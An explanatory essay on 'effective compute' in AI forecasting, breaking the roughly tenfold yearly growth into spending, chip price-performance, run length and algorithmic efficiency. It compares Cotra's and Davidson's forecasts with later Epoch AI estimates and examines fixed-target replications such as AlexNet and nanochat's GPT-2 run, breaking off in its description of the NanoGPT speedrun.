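# Effective compute: multiplying hardware, spending and algorithmic gains into one growth rate for AI

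## What effective compute is and how a tenfold yearly rate is put together

Effective compute measures the computation behind an AI system, counting better software as extra hardware. If an improved training method gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples. Forecasters use the measure to put the growth of AI on a single scale. They estimate the yearly growth in companies' spending, in the computation a dollar buys, and in the efficiency of training methods, then multiply the three rates, often getting about tenfold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that looks back at a well-known 2020 forecast, gives a typical estimate based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. Each year, computation grows 3.6-fold and developers use it 3.0 times more efficiently, for 10.7-fold growth overall.

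In that calculation, spending times the computation a dollar buys equals total computation by definition, but multiplying that total by software efficiency gives effective compute only if an empirical claim about AI training is true.

### From dollars to training compute

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a neural network uses many such calculations to adjust the network's internal numbers to fit the data, and the total number performed is the run's training compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the total for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23 FLOP. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times as many. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second, so the amount of computation a chip performs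 also depends on how long it runs.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines price-performance as the number of floating-point operations per second that a graphics processor, the usual kind of chip for AI training, can perform for each dollar of its inflation-adjusted price. Converting this to FLOP per dollar also requires the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

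An example with rough numbers shows the whole chain. By the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number handled. For 16-bit numbers that comes to 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at peak speed. Real runs fall well short of the peak. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast, known as Biological Anchors, assumed about a third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay that takes her model apart. Now keep $2 billion worth of chips busy for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds):

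2 × 10^9 dollars × 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 1/3 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about the size of the Grok 4 run. The calculation ignores servers, buildings and electricity, so a real budget of $2 billion would buy less. But its form is an accounting identity, so if it fails, someone has mismeasured one of the terms.

Growth rates are often mismeasured, so the factors may not multiply to the measured total. Epoch AI broke the growth in training compute of the largest models since 2018 into growth in chip speed (1.41x a year), number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). These multiply to about 3.6x, but measured training compute grew 4.17x a year. The gap arises because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. Epoch AI also took only the models with all three quantities on record, multiplied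 the quantities for each model and fitted a trend to the products. That gave 4.27x, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x. The fraction of peak speed that chips achieve may also have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of it.

A forecaster who multiplies growth in spending by growth in chip performance per dollar has to use the same kind of dollars for both. Epoch AI's figure of 49% yearly growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 is in constant dollars, and in ordinary dollars it is 45%. "Spending" also has two meanings. If it means the cost of a training run, priced as though the developer rented the chips, then doubling the run's length doubles its cost, so the spending figure already includes length. If it means money spent on chips and data centres, length is a separate factor. Astral Codex Ten treats length this way, presenting the 3.6x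 as willingness to spend times cheaper computation times longer runs.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.35x a year and run length grows 1.4x a year. Spending on hardware then has to grow 1.9x a year, since 1.9 × 1.35 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6.

Spending grows because bigger training runs have kept producing better models, and companies have responded by building bigger data centres. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to this increase in spending. Price-performance grows because chips' performance rises faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Training runs lengthen because developers keep their chips on a single frontier model for longer before using them for experiments, smaller models or customers.

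Run length is the factor with the nearest visible limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If a model is due on a fixed date, starting L years earlier gives L years of computing but locks in the chips and methods of the starting day. With hardware improving 1.35x a year and software 3x, those are worse by a factor of 4.05 for every year of head start. The output of the run is therefore proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which peaks at L = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate (with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. After that, compute growth slows unless developers add chips faster. Faster progress in software also shortens the longest worthwhile run, so even in the accounting, a forecaster cannot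 always change one growth rate and leave the others as they were.

The 3.6x figure is now somewhat low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable at any date, at 5x a year since 2020. It also reports that training cost is rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x. The two figures match partly by luck, because the price-performance trend covers only the years since 2023. The 3.6x figure still helps show how a tenfold rate comes about.

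### From training compute to effective compute

The software factor is the yearly multiple by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. At 3.0x, a developer who needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model last year can match it this year with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most sources call this algorithmic progress. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* suggests that this name is slightly misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

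A compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute an old method would need to match a new one. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its gain over a stated older method, called the reference method. Cotra's model, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains it, compares years instead, measuring how much better a FLOP in some later year is than a 2020 FLOP. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on takeoff speeds also combines compute with the quality of algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that later forecasting models also multiply software efficiency by training compute.

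Effective compute depends heavily on the reference method. If software improves 3x a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP measured against methods two years old, and 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP measured against methods four years old. A figure for effective compute therefore has no definite meaning unless the reference method is given. The reference cancels out of a growth rate, where one year's figure is divided by another's, but only if the software gain is the same size at every scale of training.

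That condition is the empirical assumption behind the second multiplication. It can be shown on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, so that each step to the right means ten times more compute. Models that share one method but differ in size form a rising curve. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies further left. The horizontal distance between the curves measures the gain. A tenfold gain is a full step, and a threefold gain is a little under half a step. For "three times better software" to describe the software alone, every point on the curve must move left by the same distance, though the curve need not be straight. If the old method gives capability f(log C) for compute C, the new one must give f(log C + log G), where the gain G is the same for every C.

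Suppose an old method reaches a modest score with 10^24 FLOP and a high one with 10^26, and a new method reaches the modest score with 10^23, a tenfold gain. If the gain is the same at every score, the new method needs 10^25 FLOP for the high score, and a forecaster can apply a gain measured on models trained with little compute to those trained with much more. If the new method's curve of score against compute is steeper, the high score might take only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a gain of more than thirty. If the curve is flatter, the gain at the high score could shrink to two or three. Both cases are mathematically possible, and the Epoch AI essay reports experiments on transformers, the architecture of current language models, in which the gain over older recurrent networks grew with scale.

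A leftward shift lets a developer reach an old capability on a smaller budget or a new one on the same budget. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can provide the saving without the new capability. The essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the large model, and the same gain would not give a frontier developer thirty times as much effective compute.

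### The same growth in multiples and in logarithms

If the curve does shift evenly, the two growth rates multiply. Training compute grows 3.6x a year and software efficiency 3.0x, so effective compute grows 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8x (the published 10.7x presumably comes from inputs with more decimals). In base-10 logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the calculation is 0.556 + 0.477 = 1.033. Effective compute therefore grows by slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year, and software contributes 46% of that growth on the log scale.

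A yearly multiple m equals log10(m) orders of magnitude a year, and dividing 0.301 by that figure gives the doubling time in years. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a rate of 0.122 orders of magnitude a year that would produce a tenfold rise in 8.17 years. The equivalent yearly multiple is about 1.32x.

| Factor | Multiple per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
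|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending (the remainder) | 1.9x | 0.28 | 13 months |
| Price-performance | 1.35x | 0.13 | 28 months |
| Length of training run | 1.4x | 0.15 | 25 months |
| Training compute (product of the three above) | 3.6x | 0.56 | 6.5 months |
| Software factor | 3.0x | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 10.8x | 1.03 | 3.5 months |

Growth rates are easy to combine wrongly when they are written as percentages. Growth of 3.6x is an increase of 260% and growth of 3.0x is an increase of 200%, but together they make an increase of 980%, not 460%, because the factors multiply to 10.8x. An error in a yearly factor also compounds. Over four years, growth of 10.8x a year multiplies effective compute by about 13,600, of which software contributes a factor of 81. If software growth were 2.0x a year instead of 3.0x, it would contribute a factor of 16 and the total would be about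 2,700.

The shift on a logarithmic scale can also be uneven, because the gain from better software may depend on how much training compute is used. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from modern software rises with the square root of training compute. If compute grows 3.6x a year, that gain rises 1.9x a year even if nobody discovers anything. An observer who records a software factor of 3.0x at the frontier would be seeing that 1.9x multiplied by about 1.6x from new discoveries. The product of 3.6x and 3.0x, 10.8x, would still describe past growth correctly. It would be a badly misleading forecast if compute stopped growing, because effective compute would then grow 1.6x a year rather than 3.0x.

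The line between compute and software is also partly a convention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard just to keep chips running at the same share of their peak speed as the chips get faster and training spreads over more of them. From outside, the company seems to have added hardware and made no algorithmic progress, although much of the effort went into code. Classifying this work as hardware or as software doesn't change the total, as long as it is counted only once.

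Whether a rate like 10.8x can be used for forecasting depends first on whether it is valid to multiply the factors, which requires better software to shift the curve by about the same factor at every scale, up to the largest runs. It also depends on whether the factors interact. Growth in spending might raise the software factor, or a cheaper method might change how much companies spend. Machines and methods have improved together in other technologies too, which raises the question of whether any other field has measured the two separately, multiplied them, and tested whether the result held.

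## Forecasts that multiplied the factors, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model (one powerful enough to remake the economy) would need with 2020 methods, basing her guesses on biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how much effective compute a developer could afford in each later year. Her median forecast for when the affordable amount would reach the required amount was 2053.

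### Cotra's three curves

Cotra models each of her three factors (spending, price-performance and software) with a logistic curve, which grows by a steady percentage at first and later levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists her settings.

Cotra forecast that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, or grow 1.32x a year, and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. That is six orders of magnitude, compared with twelve in the sixty years before 2020. She thought computing could get cheaper even if chip designs stopped improving, because manufacturers could spread the research cost of each design over more years and competition would then push prices down. She multiplied several possible gains from better chips and lower prices to show how a 144-fold gain might come about in roughly 20 years, which is 1.28x a year.

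Spending starts at about $1 million, the estimated cost of the final training run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. To set a ceiling on spending, Cotra looked at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which took around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She expected advanced AI to have more economic and strategic value than either, so she allowed up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP for up to five years.

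Cotra assumed that software progress would halve the compute needed to train a transformative model every two to three years, a gain of 1.26x to 1.41x a year, until the total gain reached a cap somewhere between tenfold and 100,000-fold. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.68x a year. She chose a slower rate for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can tune their methods directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but they can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so any savings have to carry over from other work. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra added that she had spent less time on software than on any other part of her forecast.

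The forecast depends on the caps on software progress as well as the yearly rates. At 3.0x a year, software improves tenfold about every two years, so progress counted from 2020 would have reached a tenfold cap during 2022 and would reach the 100,000-fold cap around 2030. Correcting Cotra's yearly rate but keeping the lowest cap would have improved her forecast very little.

### Davidson's model, where the factors have causes

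Cotra's report assumes that software improves simply with the passage of time. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended her framework to ask how quickly AI would go from hugely useful to human-level, which required him to model why software improves. In his model, software becomes more efficient as companies put more researchers and computing power into research, and AI systems later take over part of that research.

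*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post that puts newer data into Davidson's model, shows how the model calculates growth in effective compute. Each doubling of research inputs brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so if inputs grow by a factor of g each year, efficiency grows by a factor of g^1.25. Davidson originally assumed these inputs would grow 18% a year plus population growth, which gives a software factor of a little over 1.2x a year. For training compute, he assumed annual growth of 19% in the share of world output spent on computing, 55% in the share of that computing used for training, and 3% in world output, which multiply to 1.9x. With these two factors and some slow improvement in hardware, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year.

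On the log scale, software supplies less than a quarter of that growth. But in a September 2023 talk, transcribed in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024), Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. His definition of software there was wider and included prompting, tooling and scaffolding (the programs that developers wrap around a finished model) as well as training methods. Even so, his guess is much closer than his model's settings to the 46% implied by Epoch AI's later figures.

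The growth rate of effective compute determines how long the dangerous period between partial and full automation lasts. Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do every economic task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap would take ten years at a constant 2.5x a year, and less than four at 12x. But AI that could do 20% of tasks would also attract investment and speed up research, which would raise the growth rate. With those effects included, Davidson expected the gap to close in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

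The growth rates being multiplied are not independent in Davidson's model, because the factors draw on the same money. A company that expects large returns buys chips for both training runs and experiments. To reproduce a software factor of 3x, *Takeoff speeds update* has research inputs growing 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3. If a fall in investment cut input growth to 1.5x, the software factor would drop to about 1.7x. The post allows for this only roughly, in a central scenario that slows the growth of compute from 2025 onwards and slows software growth at half the rate.

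Some people make the argument without using biology. In replies to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that capability seems to follow effective compute and that developers are on track to add 1,000 to 10,000 times more of it by the end of the decade, so AI should improve by about as much as it did over the previous three years. He refers readers to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, for a fuller version. At tenfold a year, growth of that size takes three or four years. This argument doesn't need an estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires, but it depends more on the product of the factors because it uses effective compute as a proxy for capability itself.

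### The report card

By 2025 forecasters could compare the early assumptions with what had happened. Astral Codex Ten credits the comparison to John Crox, who took his figures from Epoch AI. The source is very likely the post *Takeoff speeds update*. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they left out the lengthening of training runs, which Epoch AI puts at 1.4x a year. Their big mistake was the software factor, which they set at 1.3x a year, compared with a later estimate of 3.0x.

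Alexander mistakenly writes that the forecasters expected total growth of 3.6x a year, which is his own figure for the later growth of training compute alone. *Takeoff speeds update* gives 2.5x for Davidson's original model, and dividing that by a software factor of 1.3x leaves about 1.9x for training compute.

| Factor | Davidson's 2023 settings, per year | Epoch-based figures, per year | Gap after five years |
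|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x | 24-fold |
| Software factor | 1.3x | 3.0x | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 10.8x | about 1,600-fold |

Software is the largest error, but it accounts for only 57% of the gap on the log scale. The forecast for the other factors combined was 1.9x a year against 3.6x, which leaves it 24-fold short after five years, even though most people would call the annual figure a near miss. The missing growth in run length explains a little over fivefold of that shortfall. Spending and price, the two factors that Alexander praises, account for the remaining factor of more than four.

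The tenfold figure came from putting Epoch AI's measured trends into Cotra's formula, not from Cotra or Davidson. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, has the same form. Estimates differ even when the data all come from Epoch AI. Alexander gets 10.7x a year, while *Takeoff speeds update* gets roughly 12x, starting from training compute growth of 4x to 5x.

Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistent inputs. According to a footnote in *Takeoff speeds update*, Epoch AI's headline figures were 2.6x annual growth in spending and a 35% annual improvement in hardware efficiency. Those multiply to 3.5x, but Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute was 4.6x. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI told the author that the 35% was sensitive to which years were measured.

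The bigger problem with treating the report card as a test of the method is that it compares the guess for each factor with a later estimate of that factor, and nobody measured the total. Alexander writes that AI "actually got 10.7x better every year", but that figure is also a product of two estimates. Epoch AI could check the parts of training compute against the total, because the size of developers' training runs can be estimated separately. Effective compute has no such independent measurement, so the report card can show that the inputs were wrong but not that multiplying them was right.

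*Takeoff speeds update* includes the caveat that algorithms might not act as a multiplier at all, for example because gains fail to carry over to the next generation of models. It adds that effective compute could instead behave like compute raised to a power, with better algorithms raising the exponent, so the gain would depend on the size of the run.

The revised date also gives the product only limited support, because the new growth rates account for only part of the change. Alexander reports that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch AI's numbers, puts human-level AI in 2030, in line with current opinion. The original model had AI able to automate the whole economy around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update*, faster growth alone, under conservative assumptions, moves this to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a much lower training requirement. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that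 AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis cuts the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The 2030 headline is a mean over three scenarios, which include slowdowns added by hand.

The assumed rate of software progress also affects the new requirement indirectly, because it changes where current systems sit on the scale as well as how fast they move along it. The author starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds software gains since 2022 of roughly 3x a year to reach 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. At Davidson's old rate of about 1.3x, the same training run would count as only 6 × 10^25.

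### Why the total was so sensitive

Alexander writes that Cotra's forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. The effect of each correction is easy to see if we use that round number and ignore caps and feedback.

| Yearly growth used | Product | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors as first forecast | 2.5x | 30 |
| Training compute corrected | 4.7x | 18 |
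| Software corrected | 5.7x | 16 |
| Both corrected | 10.8x | 12 |

Alexander says that correcting software alone would have brought the forecast very close to present views. That's fair on these numbers, since this correction removes 14 of the 18 surplus years, but correcting only training compute also removes 12. Each correction removes so many years because the starting rate was so slow. Doubling an annual multiple of 2.5x nearly doubles the growth rate on the log scale, while doubling 10x raises it by only 30%.

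A mistake about the required compute shifts the forecast date only once. If human-level AI needs ten times more compute than a forecaster assumed, the date slips by 2.5 years at the slow growth rate and by about one year at the fast rate. A mistake about yearly growth repeats every year, so Cotra's biological comparisons, which attracted most of the criticism, mattered less to the outcome than a growth rate that few people argued about.

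*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, explains a common defence of multiplying rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. That defence is limited here because the forecasters set both software and compute growth too low, so the errors compounded and the total error grew with each year of the forecast.

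Alexander writes in his replies at Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had only one study available for estimating software progress, and that rounding its figure up would still have left her forecast too slow. The arithmetic supports this. Over five years, software gains reach 13-fold at the study's annual rate of 1.68x, compared with 243-fold at 3.0x and less than fourfold at Cotra's 1.3x. Her choice of a rate below the study's lowered the five-year gain by a factor of 3.6, while the gap between the study's rate and 3.0x accounts for a further factor of 18. Alexander also notes that later research found measured rates differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

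A reader there suggests, less charitably, that if Cotra had used a faster software factor, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replies that most of her other settings turned out about right, which makes that explanation unlikely. The reader answers that Cotra later shortened her forecast for about five reasons, and a straightforward increase in the software factor was not among them. Her model evidently had other settings that a reasonable person could change. That weakens the claim that one bad number ruined an otherwise accurate forecast, though it doesn't establish a motive.

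Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical objection, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra used single fixed rates for price-performance and software efficiency instead of ranges. Her model therefore understated uncertainty and assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now at the middle of the debate. A range of 1.3x to 3.0x a year for software efficiency would have produced a 65-fold spread after five years.

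### How firm the compute factor is now

Training compute is the better measured of the two factors. Epoch AI currently estimates that it grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Multiplying 5x by 3.0x for software gives effective compute growth of 15x a year. Differences within the interval compound, so over five years training compute would grow about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and nearly 7,800-fold at 6x.

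If training runs stop lengthening around 2027, as Epoch AI expects, and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5x a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x, which happens to be the rate in Alexander's table. The tenfold figure would then describe growth after the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* takes 19 models with known compute and duration and calculates how much compute each could have used if its hardware had run for a full year. The results give a soft ceiling, which developers can raise by using more chips. The actual trend of 4.8x a year is approaching that ceiling.

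But they can't take an ever larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, half the rate of training compute. If longer runs account for 1.4x of the difference, the remaining 1.4x or so has to come from the largest run using a growing fraction of all AI chips, or using each chip better. This comparison is rough because the two trends cover different years. *Takeoff speeds update* forecasts spending to become a constraint at about the same time as other limits. It projects that compute will keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, after which each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

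The most capable models are also no longer reliably the ones trained with the most compute. In a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Yafah Edelman and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training and applied it to a smaller model. Post-training is the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. They thought GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat the pattern. A developer in this position has raised effective compute while lowering physical compute, so a forecaster who tracks only the size of training runs sees a decline.

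*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. Cotra's product has no term for test-time compute. A commenter defends her, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so test-time compute delivered perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost and then left the underlying trend much as it was. Even if this is right, anyone who infers the software factor from capability has to decide how much of those two years to count as better training.

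The public record for 2026 is thin. A mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Growth of 5x a year would imply a run five times that size by July 2026. The writer Dror Poleg charts the largest estimated run to date from Epoch AI's database, updated to August 2026, and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. Because the chart tracks the largest run to date, it can only rise or stay flat. If it stays flat, readers can't tell whether companies have stopped doing bigger training runs or stopped publishing enough to estimate their size.

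Company-level figures help a little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Estimating the compute used in a single training run also requires knowing its share of that capacity, which can be small. *Takeoff speeds update* compares Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train with the about $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. The training run's share was around 6%, whereas the author's scenarios had assumed something nearer half.

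## Training to an old standard again: AlexNet in 2019 and GPT-2 in 2026

Multiplying hardware gains by software gains is safest when the target never moves. Suppose researchers pick one level of performance, a fixed target, and track what it costs to reach it each year. The bill is

cost = FLOP needed × dollars per FLOP

If a better method needs a tenth of the operations and each operation costs half as much, the run costs a twentieth of what it did. This calculation uses only one point on the curve of capability against compute, so it doesn't assume that the whole curve shifts evenly. Like the calculation of training compute, it is an accounting identity, and the term most easily left out is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves.

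### AlexNet with 44 times fewer operations

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much less computation later designs needed to match it. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy (the right label is among the model's five best guesses) on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained later designs, mostly from public re-implementations, until each reached this target. They calculated the compute for each by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

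GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times more computation per pass than AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes and half the computation for each. The compute needed halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.68x a year, which Cotra took as her main evidence on software.

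Hernandez and Brown compared this with the 11x hardware gain that Moore's law would have delivered over the same seven years, and observed that the two gains multiply. Together they would have made training to AlexNet's standard 484 times cheaper (44 × 11), or 2.4x cheaper each year. The 44 was measured, but the 11 assumes a doubling every two years (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3), and Moore's law describes the density of components on a chip, not computing power per dollar. If price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for graphics processors, it rose about 7.2x over the seven years, and training became closer to 316 times cheaper.

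Hernandez and Brown also report the dollar cost of training to a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image classifier. The original benchmark cost in DawnBench, a public contest, was $2,323. Within a year of the contest's announcement, entrants had cut this to $12.60, a 184-fold fall. The FLOP needed for that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years, so much of the saving came from cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and better utilisation. Multiplying the tenfold gain by a couple of years of Moore's law would give a much smaller number than 184, because it leaves out some of these factors.

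The 44x figure is also sensitive to how the gain was measured. The original AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30x. Many of the later models first reached the target at pass 31, when the standard recipe cuts the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out that cut, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x. Other choices lowered the estimate. For example, researchers had tuned AlexNet for AlexNet-level accuracy but had tuned the later designs for higher accuracy, so more tuning could only have widened the gap.

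### Moving the target

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the rate depends heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure.

| Top-1 accuracy | Time for required compute to halve | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9x |
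| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000x |

The last row is not a credible rate of progress, because the older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so nearly all of the improvement counts as algorithmic. An easy target has the opposite effect, since early models can reach it with a bit more compute, and little of the improvement is then credited to better methods. The choice of target matters even without the last row, because 2.9x and 4.7x a year differ by a factor of about eleven after five years.

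Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too. They checked the harder ResNet-50 standard and were surprised to find a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months for AlexNet. That is somewhat reassuring, but both standards are well below the accuracies at which Erdil and Besiroglu's rates rise sharply.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own central estimate is that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or a gain of 1.4x to 8x per year. They fitted a statistical model to published results and left out re-implementations, arguing that a re-implemented old model benefits from newer software libraries. This objection seems stronger for measurements of time or money than for a count of operations, since a faster library mostly performs the same operations sooner. Their model also can't be used to test whether software gains multiply with compute,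 because the multiplication is built into its equation, which adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of effective compute each year, whatever the size of the training run.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has done something similar for language models. His nanochat is a small, public program for training a chatbot, and one of its goals is to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as cheaply as possible. Karpathy says, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge, after 3.04 hours of training on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the nanochat leaderboard lists Karpathy's run at 0.2585.

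That is a fall of about 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year, including hardware gains. This is close to the 2.4x a year for AlexNet with Moore's law as the hardware factor.

The $43,000 figure is a reconstruction. Karpathy's post, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, cites a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card, and nobody seems to have OpenAI's actual bill. The $73 figure keeps falling, since the leaderboard time was down to 2.76 hours a week after the first entry. According to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), which is not the strongest source, AI agents cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours in March. At $24 an hour for the machine, 1.80 hours costs $43, which would make the total fall in cost a thousandfold. Over seven years, that raises the annual rate only from 2.5x to 2.7x.

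In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how the 600x might break down. The yearly rates and shares below follow from his four numbers.

| Factor | Over seven years | Per year | Share on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x | 25% |
| Optimisations | 2.5x | 1.14x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x | 33% |
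| Product | 600x | 2.5x | 100% |

"Learning algorithms" here means the design of the network and the rule that adjusts it during training. "Optimisations" are code that suits a particular set of chips, so the same operations run faster or at lower precision. They make training cheaper without changing the FLOP count. GPT-2's training data was web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's is FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational text.

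Byrnes offers this as a plausibility check and says he didn't look at the details. The total comes from the nanochat result, and the hardware factor comes from a separate trend, Epoch AI's figure of 30% a year. He chose the other three factors to make up the remaining 100x, so the fact that they all multiply to the total is not evidence for any individual factor. Factors of 10, 2.5 and 4 would fit just as well.

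*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a March 2026 post, breaks down the cost reduction in an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. It starts from $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, and gets about $1,670. The post puts the remaining gap at roughly 2.25x and attributes it to better utilisation and other gains that don't reduce the FLOP count. That is close to Byrnes's 2.5x, but the hardware factors differ. The post has hardware improving 10x in five years, based on rental prices and peak speeds, while Byrnes has 6x in seven. With 6x, the post's remainder would be nearly 4x. According to the post, its inputs could be off by a factor of four.

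### A race on fixed hardware

If everyone uses the same hardware, differences in hardware prices don't affect the comparison. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The main track starts from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The trained model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

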